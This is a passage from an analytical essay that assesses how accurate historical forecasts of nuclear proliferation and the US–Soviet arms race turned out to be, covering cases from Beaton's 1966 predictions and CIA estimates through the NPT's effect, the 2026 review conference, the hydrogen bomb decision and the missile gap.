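China's test in October 1964 changed the mood outside government, and it seems to have changed Leonard Beaton's mind. In 1962 he and Maddox had argued that the right incentives could keep capable countries from building the bomb. By 1966, in *Must the Bomb Spread?*, Beaton thought that eight more countries could go nuclear between 1975 and 1985. Yusuf lists them as Canada, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa. Sixteen others, including Argentina, Australia, Finland and Turkey, could follow by 1995, for a total of 32 nuclear states. (The 24 named countries and the five existing powers make 29, so Beaton was probably also counting India, Israel and Japan.)

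Of those 24 countries, only Pakistan and South Africa have built the bomb. By 1995 South Africa had dismantled its weapons, and no more than eight countries had their own. Beaton acknowledged that arms control agreements might change the course he predicted, and the NPT came into force four years after his forecast. If the treaty did change that course, his forecast was never tested. But the treaty would then have to explain about two dozen decisions not to build a bomb, including those of countries that had shown little interest in one.

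The secret estimate of the same year was far more selective. According to Yusuf's summary, it named India as the only country able to build a bomb over the next several years, with Pakistan, South Africa and Egypt further off and dependent on foreign help. All but Egypt later built one. The list left out Israel, which began building its arsenal the following year.

India's 1974 nuclear test brought the pessimism back, this time inside government too. In a December 1975 study, the CIA named ten countries with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. It predicted more nuclear states and more kinds of them, including "closet" powers that kept their weapons secret. It concluded that policy could realistically do no more than "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts".

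The 1975 study correctly predicted that there would be more nuclear states, and South Africa and Pakistan were both undeclared nuclear powers for a time. But eight of its ten candidates have never built a bomb, so its policy advice also looks too gloomy, and it did not list North Korea, which has built one. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* covers only the years to 1966, but in the appendix Miller scores one estimate from 1974 and finds that 89 percent of its judgments were right. The agencies' accuracy had therefore not fallen back to its 1957 level, and the 1975 study may look worse partly because it lists candidates rather than making yes-or-no judgments.

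Outside experts in the 1970s increasingly expected a chain reaction, in which one country's bomb would lead a rival to build its own, and that bomb would alarm the next country. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt set out the possible chains:

- From India through Pakistan, Iran and the Arab states to Israel, and even to Brazil and Argentina.
- Through Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.
- From Libya and Egypt across the Middle East, and on to India and Pakistan.
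- From Argentina through Brazil and Chile to Venezuela.
- From Japan through the Philippines, Indonesia and Australia to West Germany, Italy and Spain.

The chains contain 22 countries. By 1977, India had already tested a nuclear device and Israel already had weapons, which leaves 20. Of those, only Pakistan has since built a bomb. South Africa and North Korea also went on to build bombs, but the chains don't include them.

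Such forecasts fail partly because they require every country in the chain to follow the one before it. If each had an even chance of doing so, a chain of five further countries would be completed only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). Pakistan did follow India, so the mechanism is real, but the forecasts wrongly assumed that the chain would continue from there.

The Brier scores below are for a hypothetical forecaster who said that every country named was certain to build the bomb, based on outcomes up to October 2026. None of the actual forecasters said this.

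| Forecast | Named countries still without a bomb | Built one later | Brier score if all were certain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaton, 1966 | 24 | 2 | 0.92 | Failed, unless the NPT met his condition |
| American estimate, 1966 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | Came true in part |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | Came true in part |
| Dunn and Overholt, 1977 | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | Failed, if read as a forecast |

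Fears that one country's nuclear weapons would lead others to build their own continued after the Cold War. In 2003 George Tenet, the head of the CIA, said that the domino theory of the new century might well be nuclear. Soon afterwards, a United Nations panel warned that the non-proliferation system was close to eroding irreversibly, which could lead to a "cascade of proliferation". Neither forecast gave a date, so they can't strictly be judged. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in 2006, and no new country has done so in the twenty years since.

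Experts do better when they must give probabilities and dates. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997 of how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists on nuclear proliferation beat generalists, although specialists on national borders had no such advantage in their own field. The proliferation specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, which suggests that they rated that danger higher than the generalists did. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, so Tetlock and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further work.

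They also describe a mistake that especially distorts long forecasts. If a country has a constant chance f of building the bomb each year, its chance of doing so within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 2 percent yearly chance becomes about 40 percent over 25 years. People who have decided that a government is dangerous tend to overlook this accumulation and give much the same odds for 5 years as for 25. That makes either their short forecasts too high or their long ones too low.

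### Bombs that surprised the forecasters

Bollfrass, who studied American, British and German archives, reported in Good Authority in 2018 that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes had been right well over 90 percent of the time. Since the 1960s, their errors had been ten times as likely to underestimate a country's progress as to exaggerate it. The errors Miller found for the 1960s were also more often underestimates, but by a much smaller margin. Bollfrass and Miller measured different things, and a country's technical progress is easier to observe than its intentions.

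The largest early error was in forecasting the first Soviet test, which came almost four years before the date judged most probable. In 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 it settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and it was still repeating that estimate in the month of the test.

The forecasts about China got worse before they got better. Yusuf recounts that in 1957 the agencies put China among the least advanced candidates. In 1960 they correctly expected a test between 1962 and 1964. Two years later, after the Soviet Union had cut back its help, they thought the test might be delayed by as much as several years beyond 1963. In a special estimate in July 1963, they acknowledged that the Chinese programme was much more ambitious than they had believed. But they still thought China's enriched uranium would probably not be ready until 1968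 or 1969, and China used it in its 1964 test.

India surprised the same agencies twice. In August 1972 they put the odds of an Indian test in the next several years at roughly even, and expected India to call it peaceful. The forecast was reasonable, but the agencies then turned their attention elsewhere and gave no warning of the test in May 1974. An official post-mortem found that each intelligence collector had assumed someone else was responsible for India. British analysts had predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. Strictly speaking, they were right, because the test came five years and four months later.

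Bollfrass attributes the error partly to an assumption that India would not use plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had said openly that it thought a peaceful underground explosion would not break any agreement. British intelligence had considered the possibility, but cut it from the version of its assessment that it shared with its allies. After the test, the Americans overcorrected. In October 1974 they judged it more likely than not that India would build nuclear weapons, and thought it might already have begun. India did not decide to build an arsenal until 1989.

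India's nuclear tests in May 1998 came as a surprise. Everyone who followed the subject knew that India could build nuclear weapons, but Yusuf found no one who had forecast that it would test again and declare itself a nuclear power that year. Pakistan's tests a few weeks later were easy to predict, since Pakistan was bound to want to respond.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2002

American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and then overcorrected, as it had with India, but with far worse consequences. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been secretly working on several ways of enriching uranium, in a programme much larger than American intelligence had known about. Iraq had also deceived the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had been visiting its declared sites for years.

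In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon before the end of the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The forecast of a weapon assumed that Iraq would be left unchecked, so the invasion of March 2003 made it impossible to test. The claim that Iraq was already rebuilding its programme was wrong. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found that it had not tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons since 1991.

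Having missed Iraq's earlier programme plausibly contributed to the later false alarm. Analysts who knew that Iraq had once hidden a large programme had reason to treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment, and Iraq encouraged the suspicion by staying vague about its weapons to deter Iran. Bollfrass calls the case a major exception to the tendency to underestimate. Governments can take only limited comfort from a good average record, since this one false alarm helped to start a war.

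## Why so few countries built the bomb

Most of the countries once listed as candidates to build a bomb never did. Either someone stopped them, or they never wanted one enough to finish building it.

In *Atomic Assurance*, a study of American alliances, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945. Ten countries built them, which leaves about twenty that considered it and stopped. More than 150 others apparently never gave it serious thought. The twenty that stopped are the best cases for studying the effect of barriers, although a strong barrier may also have kept other countries from ever starting.

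### Material, suppliers and inspectors

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to get, and the plants needed to obtain them are the main chokepoint for nuclear weapons. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion, and weapons usually need about 90 percent, so a country must have an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, but a country needs a reprocessing plant to extract it from the highly radioactive spent fuel.

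In the 1960s American officials expected fissile material to become easier to get. In January 1965 the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which President Johnson had set up after China's first test and which was led by former deputy secretary of defense Roswell Gilpatric, reported that nuclear power would probably make fissile material available in all industrial countries in the long run. Nuclear power did spread, but most countries with reactors run them on natural or low-enriched uranium, which cannot make a bomb, and have no reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have been no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Miller argues that this is because such programmes attract monitoring and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

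Japan and West Germany both acquired the means to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, but neither built a bomb, so a scarcity of fissile material does not explain every country's restraint.

India used plutonium from its Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. The main exporting countries then began to agree on common rules for nuclear sales, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The rules made it much harder to buy a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant, but Pakistan evaded them.

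Pakistan first planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which backed out in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan had another route. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco, had come home with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan's agents ordered the parts for a centrifuge plant separately from Western firms, often through front companies. They bought special steel, vacuum valves and the electrical inverters that control the machines' speed. Export lists covered complete centrifuges but left out many of the parts, so much of this trade was legal. Governments tended to add an item only after they noticed Pakistan buying it.

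Punishing Pakistan also failed. The United States cut off aid in 1979 because of the enrichment plant, but restored it in 1981 when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Yusuf counts outside help as a major long-term factor in the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that in recent decades it has come from smaller powers such as Pakistan and North Korea. The exporters' club had less influence over these countries.

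The NPT added inspections. Members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material, in return for keeping access to civil nuclear technology. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

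Iraq came close with a programme it hid from inspectors. CSIS reports that in 1991 Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Iraq may have been less than a year from a first test. The agency's board then confirmed that inspectors should also look for undeclared material, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that gives them wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

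In 1992 inspectors in North Korea found that their samples did not match what the government had declared, but they had no power to make it comply. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors can only tell other governments that a country is cheating, and those governments must then be willing and able to act.

### Protecting allies and threatening them

A country that trusts an American promise to defend it has less need for its own bomb. But many allies did not fully trust that promise. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy's finding that 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. They included West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which all hosted large American forces and American nuclear weapons.

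By Lanoszka's count, one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact at least considered getting nuclear weapons, compared with five of fourteen NATO allies. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the Soviet prohibition that McNamara noted in his table.

West Germany is the best-studied case of an ally that gave up seeking the bomb. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, traces its pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and argues that American protection alone did not end it, because German leaders could never be sure the protection would last. Washington had to threaten to abandon West Germany if it went ahead and promise to stay if it gave up. On this theory, the threat works only on an ally that depends heavily on its protector for defence, as West Germany did.

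The Gilpatric report offers some support from the time. Some members of the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation suggested telling the Germans that American forces could not stay if West Germany had its own nuclear weapons. Others thought West Germany would need a share in a joint NATO nuclear force to keep it from building its own. President Johnson later dropped the main plan for such a force. According to Miller, this weakened the American promise and led Bonn to consider nuclear weapons again. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969.

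Lanoszka doubts that threats of abandonment can work this way. If an ally wants the bomb because it fears abandonment, a threat to abandon it should make it want the bomb more. Gerzhoy answers that the threat comes with a promise, but Miller points out that Gerzhoy leaves unclear how much reassurance is enough. West Germany also faced pressure from France and the Soviet Union, which both strongly opposed a German bomb, and the committee thought the Germans knew it. American pressure probably mattered a great deal, but it is hard to say that it would have been enough by itself.

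The United States pressed South Korea more bluntly. President Park Chung-hee's government began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn one of its two divisions from the country, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Between 1974 and 1976 the United States warned that its support for South Korea's civil reactors and the wider relationship were at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant the next year.

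In 1977 President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and fears of a South Korean bomb returned. Lanoszka describes a meeting that year at which a South Korean nuclear scientist asked for the same "nuclear umbrella" that Japan had. The American ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had one. Carter eventually kept the troops there, but South Korea kept violating the inspection rules into the early 1980s. Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to keep an ally from becoming interested in nuclear weapons than to end that interest later. He also thinks South Korea was an easy target because of the state of its programme.

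### How many governments wanted the bomb

Some scholars think all these barriers get too much credit. John Mueller, in *Atomic Obsession* (2010), argues that nuclear weapons are expensive and bring most countries little security or prestige, so most governments had good reason to do without them. Etel Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), argues that leaders who rely on exports and foreign investment to stay in power have more to lose from a nuclear programme than leaders who run closed economies.

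In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans argues that the decision to build the bomb takes an unusual leader, one who fears an enemy intensely and feels sure that the nation can stand up to it. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he examines countries that tried and failed. Many of their rulers interfered with the scientists and managed the work badly, so programmes dragged on for years or collapsed.

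Much of the record fits these accounts. NIE 4-63 found that every Canadian party opposed a bomb, and nobody had to threaten Canada. Sweden seriously studied building a bomb in the 1950s, but the idea divided the governing Social Democrats and competed with conventional forces for money. It gave up the idea and signed the NPT in 1968. Libya bought centrifuge equipment from Khan's network but never got a working enrichment plant.

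South Korea and Taiwan are harder for the demand-side account to explain. Both were capable, export-led economies in the 1970s, the kind that Solingen expects to forgo the bomb, yet both had weapons programmes until the United States pressured them to stop. Solingen can reply that the pressure worked because they depended so much on trade. That is plausible, but US pressure would still be part of the explanation.

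The mismanagement argument has a similar weakness, because it can be impossible to tell from the outside whether bad management or export controls damaged a programme. Export controls make a programme slower and more expensive, since engineers have to make or smuggle what they could otherwise have bought, and badly run programmes suffer most from this.

### Measuring the effect of sanctions and the NPT

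Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that when the threat of sanctions is credible, governments that would suffer badly from them never start a nuclear weapons programme. Those that start anyway are mostly isolated regimes that can withstand sanctions. Sanctions therefore often fail once imposed, which has given them a poor reputation, even when the threat of them is working well.

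*Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the researcher's work, reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The change followed an American policy, launched in 1976, that made military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb. Countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. Miller studied the effect of sanctions using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a record of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred new ones.

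The timing is suggestive, but other things changed in the same years. More countries joined the NPT, suppliers tightened their rules, and some of the countries most interested in building a bomb had already started. Lanoszka also objects that Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may not have learned from their example. That is a fair point about those two cases, but Congress also wrote the threat of sanctions into law, which other governments could read.

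Solingen and Miller expect much the same countries to abstain, because an economy that depends on trade is also vulnerable to sanctions. The best evidence for Miller is therefore the drop after the late 1970s, which trade dependence alone would not predict unless many economies opened up at the same time.

The effect of the NPT is harder to measure because countries choose whether to join. Suppose there are 100 countries. Eighty have no interest in the bomb, and the other twenty each have a 10 percent chance of pursuing it in any year. The treaty has no effect on anyone, but all the uninterested countries join, along with half of the interested ones.

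| | Uninterested countries | Interested countries | Average yearly chance of pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 80 | 10 | 1.1 percent |
| Non-members | 0 | 10 | 10 percent |

Members of the treaty look about nine times less likely to pursue the bomb than non-members, even though the treaty had no effect. A fair comparison has to match members with non-members that were about equally interested in the bomb to begin with.

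In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on proliferation. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its circumstances, and then compared similar cases inside and outside it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* gives their main result as a 6.65 percent yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons for non-members and a 1.14 percent chance for members. Of the 13 earlier studies they reviewed, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no clear relationship.

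Their method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. But by their own tests, hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The treaty therefore probably restrained some of its members, though the true effect may be much smaller than the gap between the two percentages.

### Did Kennedy's warning defeat itself?

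If these barriers worked, Kennedy's forecast may have failed because governments took it seriously and acted. The dates seem at first to fit this explanation. Kennedy gave his warning in March 1963, the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in August, the Gilpatric committee reported in January 1965, and the NPT opened for signature in 1968.

But governments were already working on the problem. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* traces the treaty back to the Irish Resolution, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1961. It called for an agreement under which countries with nuclear weapons would not pass them on and other countries would not acquire them. Kennedy was already seeking a test ban when he gave his figures, but the one he got did little to hinder new nuclear states. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that announced a first test after China's,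 all tested underground, which the test ban allowed.

The Gilpatric committee is better evidence that alarm changed minds. Its members began with different views but unanimously concluded that the United States should try much harder to stop the spread. They wrote that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return", and that without energetic action a rush of new weapons programmes might begin within months. Their forecast was conditional, however, because they also said that a major effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding" the spread.

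The committee wanted a non-proliferation treaty, a full test ban, nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa, and a plan for each country likely to seek the bomb. For India, the plan combined help with prestigious scientific projects, support for a larger role at the United Nations and, if necessary, a promise of American action after a nuclear attack on India. If India went ahead with a bomb anyway, Washington would reconsider its aid. For Israel, the committee proposed keeping American assurances against an Egyptian conquest only as long as Israel had no nuclear weapons.

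The report attributes the danger to reactors and China's test, and does not mention Kennedy's figures. Johnson kept the report tightly secret and never formally issued the draft directive that would have put it into effect. Later governments adopted several of its ideas, including the treaty and a nuclear-free zone in Latin America, but that is weak evidence of its influence because others were proposing the same things.

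China's test also explains the NPT more simply than Kennedy's forecast does. According to CSIS, the shock of the test brought the United States and the Soviet Union together on a treaty. CSIS also describes a model by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in which the two superpowers colluded, each holding back its own allies.

The dates are the strongest evidence against the view that Kennedy's forecast failed because it prompted action to prevent it. The NPT came into force in March 1970, so it can hardly explain why there were fewer than ten nuclear powers that year, unless countries were already holding back in expectation of it. The American sanctions policy began in 1976, after Kennedy's 1975 deadline. The politics and costs described in NIE 4-63 were already holding countries back in June 1963, so Kennedy's numbers were probably too high when he gave them.

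To show that his warning caused the restraint, we would need records of officials adopting a policy because of the forecast, and evidence that enough governments dropped a serious programme because of that policy. On the broad count there were seven nuclear states at the end of 1975, so eight more governments would have to have been on course for a bomb by then. West Germany is a plausible candidate and Sweden a possible one, but six others are hard to name.

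The idea that forecasts prompted action that stopped them coming true fits the 1970s better. South Korea and Taiwan were both on the CIA's list of December 1975, and American pressure stopped both programmes. That pressure came from Washington's general alarm after India's test rather than from the CIA's study, because Washington had begun to press South Korea before the study appeared.

### The position in late 2026

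Iran is the country most likely to join the nine nuclear-armed states. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them later that month. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is most of the way to weapons grade. In the months afterwards, inspectors could not verify what had happened to it.

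Bombing a country's equipment temporarily reduces what it can build, but it can also strengthen the wish for a deterrent and give the government a reason to keep inspectors out. Anyone who uses only the state of Iran's centrifuges to predict whether it will build a bomb would repeat the mistake of the 1960s. A settlement would need incentives as well as threats. Miller (2019) argued that sanctions relief must be prompt and meaningful if sanctions are to remain useful for bargaining.

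The attacks also dominated the NPT review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference ended without an agreed document, as it had in 2015 and 2022. Its president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

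The conference's failure to agree on a final document is less alarming as a sign of nuclear spread than it sounds. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and no new state acquired nuclear weapons after the first two. The treaty's obligations also remain in force without a final document. A member leaving the treaty would matter much more, especially one with Iran's stock of uranium.

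North Korea has shown that a poor, isolated country can keep the bomb despite heavy pressure. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly three decades of American efforts against its programme had achieved only limited success. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads at the start of 2025. By the last day of the UN nonproliferation talks in New York, the draft no longer even expressed concern about the North Korean programme, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

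Doubts about American protection have also revived debate among allies about building their own weapons. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might do so if the North Korean threat grew. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Germany's Friedrich Merz has preferred to talk with France and Britain about sharing their nuclear protection. None of the three countries is known to have started a weapons programme.

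Lanoszka finds that large, unilateral withdrawals of American troops turn an ally's ordinary doubts about American protection into interest in a bomb, so the history of West Germany and South Korea suggests watching troop levels. Access to enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce material for a bomb, also matters. For decades, agreements with the United States kept South Korea from reprocessing spent fuel, but in a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing there.

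## Forecasts that the superpower arms race could not be stopped

Sweden could give up the bomb even if no other country did. This was harder for the United States and the Soviet Union, because each already had nuclear weapons and decided what to build next partly by guessing what the other would build. Neither depended on the other for material or protection, so export controls and threats to withdraw support were of little use.

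In the 1930s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described such a race with a pair of equations. If x and y are the two arsenals, and the two sides behave alike, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here k is how strongly each side reacts to the other's arsenal, a is how much the burden of its own arsenal slows its building, and g is how much it builds out of general hostility. If k is larger than a, both arsenals grow without limit. If a is larger, they level off at g/(a − k). With a = 1 and k = 0.9, they level off at 10g, and if k then falls to 0.5, they shrink to 2g. A race can therefore grow for decades and still reverse if the two sides come to fear each other less and k falls. The model is crude, since it leaves out bargaining, but it shows why years of growth don't prove that a race has no limit.

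### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly. Within weeks, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers for their view. Their chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

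The General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none of the eight members present would endorse a programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. Deuterium was cheap, and a designer could make the bomb more powerful by adding more of it, so the only limit was what an aircraft or ship could carry. A weapon hundreds of times more powerful than existing bombs would mainly kill civilians. The members were not against the arms race in general, since in the same report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) they asked for more fissile material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield.

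The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the weapon. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge. According to the report, some members would make American restraint depend on the Soviet response.

All eight committee members had to answer the argument that the Soviets might build the hydrogen bomb anyway. Six of them replied that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb about as well as an American hydrogen bomb could. Fermi and Rabi thought a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. The committee had also concluded that nobody could be sure a design worked without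 exploding one, so any country developing the bomb would have had to break a ban on testing to be sure of its design.

One of the five commissioners, Lewis Strauss, argued the other side. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he pointed out that scientists had also called the atomic bomb "superlatively destructive" when they first imagined it. He also doubted that moral objections would restrain an atheist government. In a report printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission described a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more and left the question to the president.

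On 31 January 1950, Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes to discuss the hydrogen bomb. According to a State Department official's later account, he asked whether the Russians could build one, the advisers said they could, and he replied that in that case there was no choice. He announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue.

The argument Truman accepted depends on two premises, that the Soviets would build the bomb whatever the Americans did and that the United States would be in serious danger if the Soviets had it first. Truman asked only whether the Soviets could build the bomb, while the six had mainly denied the danger.

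### Whether restraint could have worked

The committee's technical forecast was good. The United States tested a hydrogen device of about 10 megatons on 1 November 1952, three years after the committee met. But the six were too hopeful about the Soviet Union when they wrote that it was "by no means certain" that the Russians would have the weapon within a decade. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, and in November 1955 they tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb.

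Later research mostly supports the claim that the Soviets would have gone ahead. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a history based partly on Soviet sources, David Holloway shows that serious Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began in 1948, well before Truman's announcement. Andrei Sakharov, who designed the 1953 bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This is strong evidence that a one-sided American promise would have failed to stop the Soviets, but weaker evidence that a mutual test ban would have failed, since Moscow never had a chance to accept or refuse one.

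The danger of waiting looks smaller in hindsight. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He argued that the United States could have held off until the Soviets tested and then caught up quickly, protected in the meantime by its atomic arsenal. That arsenal included a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, tested in the same month as the first hydrogen device. York was writing with knowledge of how the Soviet programme had turned out, which Truman lacked.

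Another chance came in 1952, when a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime science chief, suggested postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and seeking an agreement that nobody would hold one. The government tested on schedule, days before a presidential election. Stalin might well have refused, but making an offer to find out would have delayed the test by only months.

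Oppenheimer had by then stopped opposing the weapon itself. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* attributes his change of mind largely to his belief that a Soviet bomb was inevitable. At his 1954 security hearing, he instead said that the new 1951 design was so "technically sweet" that one could not argue against trying it. If so, the belief that nobody could stop the weapon became more persuasive partly because the weapon had become more attractive to build.

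### The 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on the same kind of rocket. The forecast of 500 Soviet missiles comes from an estimate made that December, but the analysts had no evidence that Moscow planned to build that many.

The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) forecast that the first ten missiles would be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. A force of 100 could follow a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten, between mid-1960 and mid-1962. The analysts chose the figure of 500 "arbitrarily" to test whether the Soviet economy could support a large programme. They calculated that it would require 50 launch sites or 50 missile trains, more than 700 missiles including those for tests and training, about 28,000 crew, and between $2.2 billion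 and $3.5 billion. They concluded that the Soviet economy could manage any version of the programme.

So far this was an estimate of what the Soviets could build. But according to the CIA text, the agencies also believed that Moscow would seek a "substantial" missile force as fast as possible, and a footnote defines "substantial" as 500 missiles. This turned an arbitrary number into a description of Soviet aims, the same mistake as counting every country able to build a bomb as a future nuclear state.

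Intelligence officers also had a reason to estimate high. According to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, they thought that too low an estimate could bring disaster, while too high an estimate would only provide extra insurance. Garthoff, who had worked on such estimates himself, points out that this reasoning ignored how the American response affected what the Soviets then built. Between 1955 and 1957, the agencies had already overestimated the Soviet heavy bomber force, projecting 700 to 800 aircraft. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 converted into tankers.

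Estimates of the Soviet missile force came down slowly. By 1960 the U.S. intelligence agencies expected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, according to a *National Intelligence Estimate* that the State Department later published. The armed services disagreed predictably. In August 1960 the Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, expected about 200 by the following summer, while the Army and Navy expected about 50, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. All these estimates were too high. The Soviet Union had put only four of its clumsy first missiles into service and was waiting for a better model.

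To show that missiles were absent, the analysts had to look at every place they might be. U-2 spy planes could not cover enough ground, and President Eisenhower stopped their flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months to avoid provoking Moscow. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights had. A year later, analysts had enough pictures to settle the question, with help from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West. The missile gap turned out to favour the United States, and probably had since 1959.

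By then the false forecast had helped to speed up the race. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the United States started or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957. McNamara, who oversaw much of the build-up, said in 1967 that the United States had built more than it needed because it could not be sure of Soviet plans, and that the Soviets had then reacted. Soviet ICBM launchers levelled off at 209 in 1963–65, then rose again and reached 1,450 in 1971, the number the Air Force had predicted for 1966.

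The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the idea that each side simply reacted to the other. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he showed that after the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were mostly too low. If exaggerated fears drove American building, it should have sped up when the estimates were high and slowed when they were low, but the record fits that pattern only roughly. America stopped adding ICBM launchers in 1967, while the Soviets were still adding them quickly, and turned instead to putting several warheads on each missile.

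### Snow's certainty

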